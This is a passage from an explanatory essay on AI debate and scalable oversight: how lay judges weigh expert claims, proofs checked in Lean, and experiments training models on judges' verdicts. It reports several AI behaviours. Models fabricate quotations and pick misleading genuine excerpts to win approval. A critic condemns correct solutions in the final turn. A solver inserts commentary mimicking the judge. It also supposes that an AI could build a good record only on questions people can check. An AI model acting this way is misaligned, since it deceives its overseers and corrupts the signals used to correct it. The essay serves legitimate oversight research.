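Honest experts face the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano observe that specialists can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer much more often than they can write an argument of reasonable length that a layperson could verify step by step. Specialists think in concepts that laypeople don't have, and they trust those concepts partly because they have seen them work in many cases. A doctor may correctly recognise a rash at once but struggle to prove to a layperson that it isn't something else.

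Without those concepts, the argument becomes long and fragile. Two of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out had around 30 parts when less than half of the structure was complete. If an argument needs 60 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be correct, the chance that they all are is only 55%. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater, and thought this was probably unreasonable to ask. The assumption that the decisive information fits in a few excerpts fails in such cases, even though the expert is honest and eager to help.

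*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a theoretical response. One debater breaks the problem into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true, without having to identify a false one. The honest debater can then express justified doubt without solving every part. This improves the mathematics of debate between AI systems with limited computing power, but it doesn't show that a person could follow such a debate, or that a specialist's intuitions can be broken into claims a person could judge.

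### Deciding whom to believe

A person who cannot assess the reasons for a claim can still assess the people who make it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts in this way is often most rational. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that a specialist has good reasons for a claim, even if the layperson doesn't have those reasons and couldn't understand them. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would usually end up with worse beliefs.

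Specialists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. The work drew on many different skills, and no author could have done it all or vouched for it all from personal knowledge. If even physicists cannot avoid this dependence, reading a few excerpts from the paper will not free a layperson from it.

Hardwig's argument explains why people should defer to experts, but it gives little help when two experts disagree. Alvin Goldman took up that problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) and considered five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

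| Evidence | What a layperson can learn from it | Difficulty when the expert is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether one side answers objections and the other avoids them | A model can sound fluent and confident when it is wrong. |
| Agreement from other experts | Whether people who looked into the matter separately reached the same conclusion | Several AI systems may share training data and errors. |
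| Assessments of the experts, including qualifications | Whether people who know the field consider them competent | A test score may not apply to the question at hand. |
| Interests and biases | Whether somebody gains from a particular answer | Nobody may know what the system is aiming for. |
| Track record | How often the expert has been right before | The record covers only questions that somebody could check. |

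Goldman's discussion of agreement shows why counting experts can mislead. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of an answer because one expert supports it, and then a second expert agrees. If the second expert has studied the question independently, and would endorse the answer 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the judge should now be about 94% sure. If the second expert just repeats whatever the first one says, the judge should stay at 80%, no matter how many such followers agree. Two copies of one AI model probably fall between these cases, and much closer to the follower if they share a mistaken belief.

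Track records are especially useful because a layperson can check some of an expert's claims after the event. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse using a calculation that hardly anyone can verify, but everyone can see whether the eclipse happens. If the astronomer has been right many times, the public has good grounds to trust the next prediction, even without being able to do the mathematics.

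Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had some information of this kind, since they knew that the AI was right most of the time. If they had accepted every answer, they would have scored slightly higher than they did by researching each question. On those questions, knowing that the AI was usually right was at least as useful as searching through the evidence.

Yet a person who always defers catches no errors. A track record is also a guide to new questions only if the expert behaves the same way on them. An astronomer has no way to be accurate only about the eclipses that people will watch. But a dishonest AI system that could tell when people were able to check its answers might build an excellent record on those and mislead people about the rest. Indirect evidence is therefore more useful for detecting honest incompetence than for detecting the deliberate deception that debate and consultancy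 experiments try to imitate.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers evidence that judges can rely on without trusting the author or understanding the argument. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. An author therefore gains nothing by hiding an error among thousands of correct steps, the kind of obfuscation that defeated Barnes and Christiano's judges.

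The person must still decide whether the formal theorem matches the intended claim. A result from January 2026 shows how much can depend on this. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs, together proved a result about a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his co-authors. Nat Sothanaphan then rewrote the Lean proof in ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

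The problem concerns factorials. The factorial of a whole number *n*, written *n*!, is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The question is roughly whether one can find whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that:

- *a* and *b* are each at least some fixed fraction of *n*;
- *a* + *b* is larger than *n* by more than a chosen multiple of log *n*;
- *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! exactly.

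As stated here, the question has a trivial answer. If *a* and *b* both equal *n*, the two products in the last condition are identical, so one divides the other. The sum *a* + *b* also exceeds *n* by *n*, which is far more than any fixed multiple of log *n* once *n* is large. Lean would correctly accept this as a complete proof because the statement is true, but it isn't what a mathematician would want to know.

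Contributors to a website that catalogues Erdős's problems had to work out what he must have meant. The theorem that the AI systems proved also requires *a* and *b* to stay below *n* by a fixed fraction, which rules out the easy answer. Lean could not have supplied this condition or detected that it was missing, so somebody had to know what would make the question interesting.

A reader who doesn't know the conventions of a formal language could approve a statement that differs from the one intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 unless the author specifies a different kind of number. If nothing in a theorem ensures that *a* + *b* is at least *n*, the expression *a* + *b* − *n* can therefore equal zero where the reader expects a negative number.

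Reading the theorem still takes much less expertise than reading the proof. The three conditions above fit in a few lines, and a patient reader who knows what a factorial is can test them on small numbers. But the method works only for claims that someone can state formally. A programmer may be able to specify exactly what a sorting program should do, but nobody has a formal definition of a safe drug or a fair contract.

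## What happens when models are trained on these judges' verdicts

Claims about drugs or contracts need a judge who weighs evidence, and training a model on that judge's verdicts, as in RLHF, can make the model better at swaying the judge. The judge approves or rejects each answer and its evidence, training makes the approved kind more common, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. A proof checker, by contrast, applies the same rules however many proofs the model submits.

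Most of the accuracy figures so far come from judges facing experts who had not been trained on judges' verdicts. These figures may therefore overstate how accurate the same judges would be after such training. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and judges accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Training then changes only how convincing the wrong answers are, and judges now accept 80% of them.

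| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 24 |
| All answers accepted | 75 | 87 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 84% | 72% |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 81% | 69% |

The model is no more truthful than before, but approval would rise by 12 points, and the developers might mistake that for progress. A judge who approved everything would now be correct slightly more often.

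A rise in the approval rate doesn't show what caused it. The rate could go from 75% to 80% because the model gets 80 answers out of 100 right instead of 70, or because it still gets 70 right but judges accept 57% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. Training favours whichever change is easier for the model to make, and on hard questions that may be getting judges to accept more wrong answers.

### People with three minutes and the whole text

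Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in people. Their model, a version of Llama 2, had to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. They first trained it to imitate the human experts from Michael and colleagues' experiment, then to get high scores from a reward model, a program that predicts human approval. One reward model had learned from the human verdicts in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and another from users' comparisons of chatbot replies on the website Chatbot Arena. In a separate experiment, they trained a different model to write computer programs, rewarding it when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

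Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the models' answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had written each answer. They had three minutes per answer, with the text in front of them, and correct verdicts earned them twice as much. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| | Reading, reward from Khan and colleagues' judges | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
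|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After the training based on Khan and colleagues' judges, the freelancers did worse than chance, even though they could read the text. They used the full three minutes for both versions, so they don't seem to have become careless. In the invented example, if judges accepted 65% of wrong answers instead of 41%, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 84% to 76%.

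Training changed how the model misused evidence. Both versions made up quotations and facts, but the untrained model's fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, whereas the trained model's supported its answer. The trained model was also better at picking genuine fragments that seemed to favour a wrong answer. It contradicted itself less, and its errors about cause and effect were subtler. An exact-match check would have exposed the invented quotations but not the misleading use of genuine fragments.

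The team also trained models on the answer key instead of predicted approval. Correctness then rose, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

### What the model and its judge could read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the reading experiments. The reward models never received the story, and the model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly a tenth of an average text. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the shortened texts as lacking enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, each model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

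They then ran a corrected version with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both that model and the reward model the full text of the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the old restrictions back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They corrected only the Chatbot Arena setting and did not repeat the tests with people.

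Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's group. The group withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real supervisors don't have time to check long articles. In the reply, the group compares this with the hidden-story debates and adds that popular training software often cuts texts short.

This is a reasonable argument for limiting what the judge sees, but not what the model sees. In the hidden-story debates, the expert has read the story. A model that has seen a tenth of it can rarely learn to answer correctly, so persuasion is almost the only thing it can improve. The corrected run removed the other half of the problem by giving the reward model the story, which left no access gap to exploit. Wen and colleagues' results still show that training on approval can make people worse at spotting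 errors, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so.

### Training debaters on hidden stories

Arnesen and colleagues trained an AI expert to persuade an AI judge, and only the expert could read the whole story. The expert was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which first imitated earlier debates and then debated copies of itself. The judge was the version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts.

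For training, the team compared pairs of alternative speeches for the same side. They estimated how confident the judge would be in that side at the end of the debate after each speech, and used the difference to set a target for the model:

target probability of preferring speech 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the judge's final confidence after each speech, and γ is a constant the researchers choose. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If γ were 5 and the two speeches left the judge 80% and 60% confident, the target would be 73%. If they left the judge equally confident, it would be 50%.

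After this training, the AI judge's accuracy in debates rose by 4 points, far more than chance would explain. Training consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent brought no such improvement, which agrees with Khan and colleagues' results for more persuasive experts.

The experiment shows that trained debaters can help a judge choose correctly. Because the experts argued for assigned answers, it does not show whether a model trained this way would give truthful answers when free to choose its own. The judge had also learned from people's reactions to earlier experts, and people might react differently to debaters trained against this judge.

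### Which mistakes a critic prevents

Accepting a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model to repeat flawed reasoning, whereas a rejection only withholds a reward. Elasky and colleagues measured both kinds of error in AI judges' verdicts on programs and puzzles, but did not train a model on them. A critic helped in three of their five pairings. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the invented example, lowering acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 30% would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 84% to 87.5%.

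In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposed program rejected a total only if it was smaller than *n*. The AI judge traced the supplied examples and approved the program. A critic then pointed out that the total can never be below 2*n* − 1. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, yet the program would try to build a tree with a total of 3. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

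In one of the pairings where the critic didn't help, Elasky and colleagues found evidence that the judge had done some checking for 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 31% with one.

A month later, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems, and debate now helped five of eight pairings. A commenter objected that the main score could favour debate because it penalises judges who approve nearly everything, as judges in consultancy tend to. The team replied that plain accuracy also rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successful pairings, so the objection casts more doubt on the size of the benefit than on its existence.

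In the follow-up, judges did much worse on solutions that the critic had misjudged. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were often just endorsing the critic's opinion, though those solutions may simply have been harder. If judges do follow the critic, their verdicts depend on the critic's honesty, and these critics had not been rewarded in training for winning.

### Critics that attack right answers

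In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen model, one to solve competition mathematics problems and the other to criticise the solutions. The judge was a weaker AI model, Llama 3.1 8B. The solver earned a reward when the judge accepted a solution, and the critic earned one when the judge rejected it.

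The solver improved during training and ended up more accurate than a solver trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the correct answers. With a stronger AI judge, the methods gave similar results because that judge could recognize nearly all the correct solutions.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, it first called a solution correct and then denounced it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The weaker judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, and after about 50 rounds of training its verdicts became much less accurate.

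The solver probably kept improving because the training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and rewarded each one relative to their average. If the judge comes to accept only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, right solutions still tend to score above the average, so the solver still learns to produce them. Such a judge can be useful for training even if its verdicts don't help someone who needs to know whether a particular solution is right.

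Wells and colleagues call these results preliminary. They come from one run of each method, and the team put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the method without a critic.

The number of verdicts needed for such training runs helps explain why the judges are AI models. Each round used 512 debates, so 100 rounds need 51,200 verdicts. At three minutes per verdict, people would take 2,560 hours to give them.

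### A judge that stays reliable for longer

A Google DeepMind team got better results by limiting what the critic could write. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human judge. The judge here was a smaller Gemini model that did not change during training. In the standard version it saw only the solution. In the debate version it also saw a critique limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour of the solution, and the critic's was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

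Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting flaws in how the judge assigns it. To detect it, the team tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) ÷ √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the invented example at the start, the score falls from 0.53 to 0.14.

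In the standard version, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's score fell steadily. The solver had learned to insert commentary written to look like the judge's or the critic's. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained this. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the standard version and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the standard version and that model. The two-point gain is small, and the calculation that makes it look almost certain treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key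 cannot see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

The word limit was essential because the judge favoured length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is probably the normal outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

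The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then regularly made up quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate.

#### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that critics who did not train alongside the solver brought no benefit. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* points the other way. The group imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and favouring those that an AI judge scored highly. If a program draws *n* solutions at random, with replacement, and keeps the best, the chance that it ends up with the solution ranked *r*th from the bottom is:

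(*r* ÷ 50)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1) ÷ 50)ⁿ

With ten draws, the judge's favourite is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way made them more persuasive but less accurate. Showing the judge a critique reversed the loss of accuracy, but choosing the most damaging critiques added no clear benefit.

The experiments used different models, and Arcadia Alignment's main results come from only 28 problems. Its selection can also only pick from what a model already writes, while a solver in a long training run has time to find and exploit the errors that a fixed critic misses. This difference would explain both results, and the group suggests that trained critics might become useful under heavier optimisation.

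Results with AI judges may not carry over to people. Carro and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after reading debates. When they gave AI judges the same task, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. People may also resist some tricks that work on a small model, such as writing in a solution that the judge has approved it, and fall for others.

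### Training on excerpts alone

The most direct test of training with snippets would start with an expert model that has read the whole source. People who cannot see the source would approve or reject the model's answers based only on verified quotations. Researchers would then train the model on those verdicts and grade its answers against a key. It is unclear whether anyone has published such an experiment, and the closest ones each differ from it in an important way.

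GopherCite's raters judged answers using a quotation and a page title. Its developers later tested its truthfulness, but their comparison with the original Gopher did not isolate the effect of training on the raters' verdicts. Wen and colleagues used verdicts from people who had not seen the story, but those people had read arguments as well as quotations, and the model was given only a fragment of the text during training. Arnesen and colleagues gave their experts the whole story and then measured the accuracy of an AI judge, not the truthfulness of answers that the experts chose for themselves.

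Training may go better than it did for Wen and colleagues if the model can submit only verified quotations, because it then cannot invent evidence or add a misleading explanation. Its best way to defend a wrong answer is to find the most misleading genuine passage. Once it can do that reliably, further training can do little to make it more misleading, whereas a model writing free prose has no such limit. The limit on how much quotations can mislead judges may still be high, since genuine sentences misled some of Perez and colleagues' readers, but also showing judges excerpts for the other answer should lower it.

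To test this prediction, researchers would need to report correctness and the share of wrong answers accepted, both before and after training. They would also need to compare excerpts from one side with excerpts from both. A reward model trained on a few thousand human verdicts could supply the rest of the verdicts needed for training, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which used about 8,500. People would then have to judge the trained model's answers themselves, because the reward model might have weaknesses that human judges don't.
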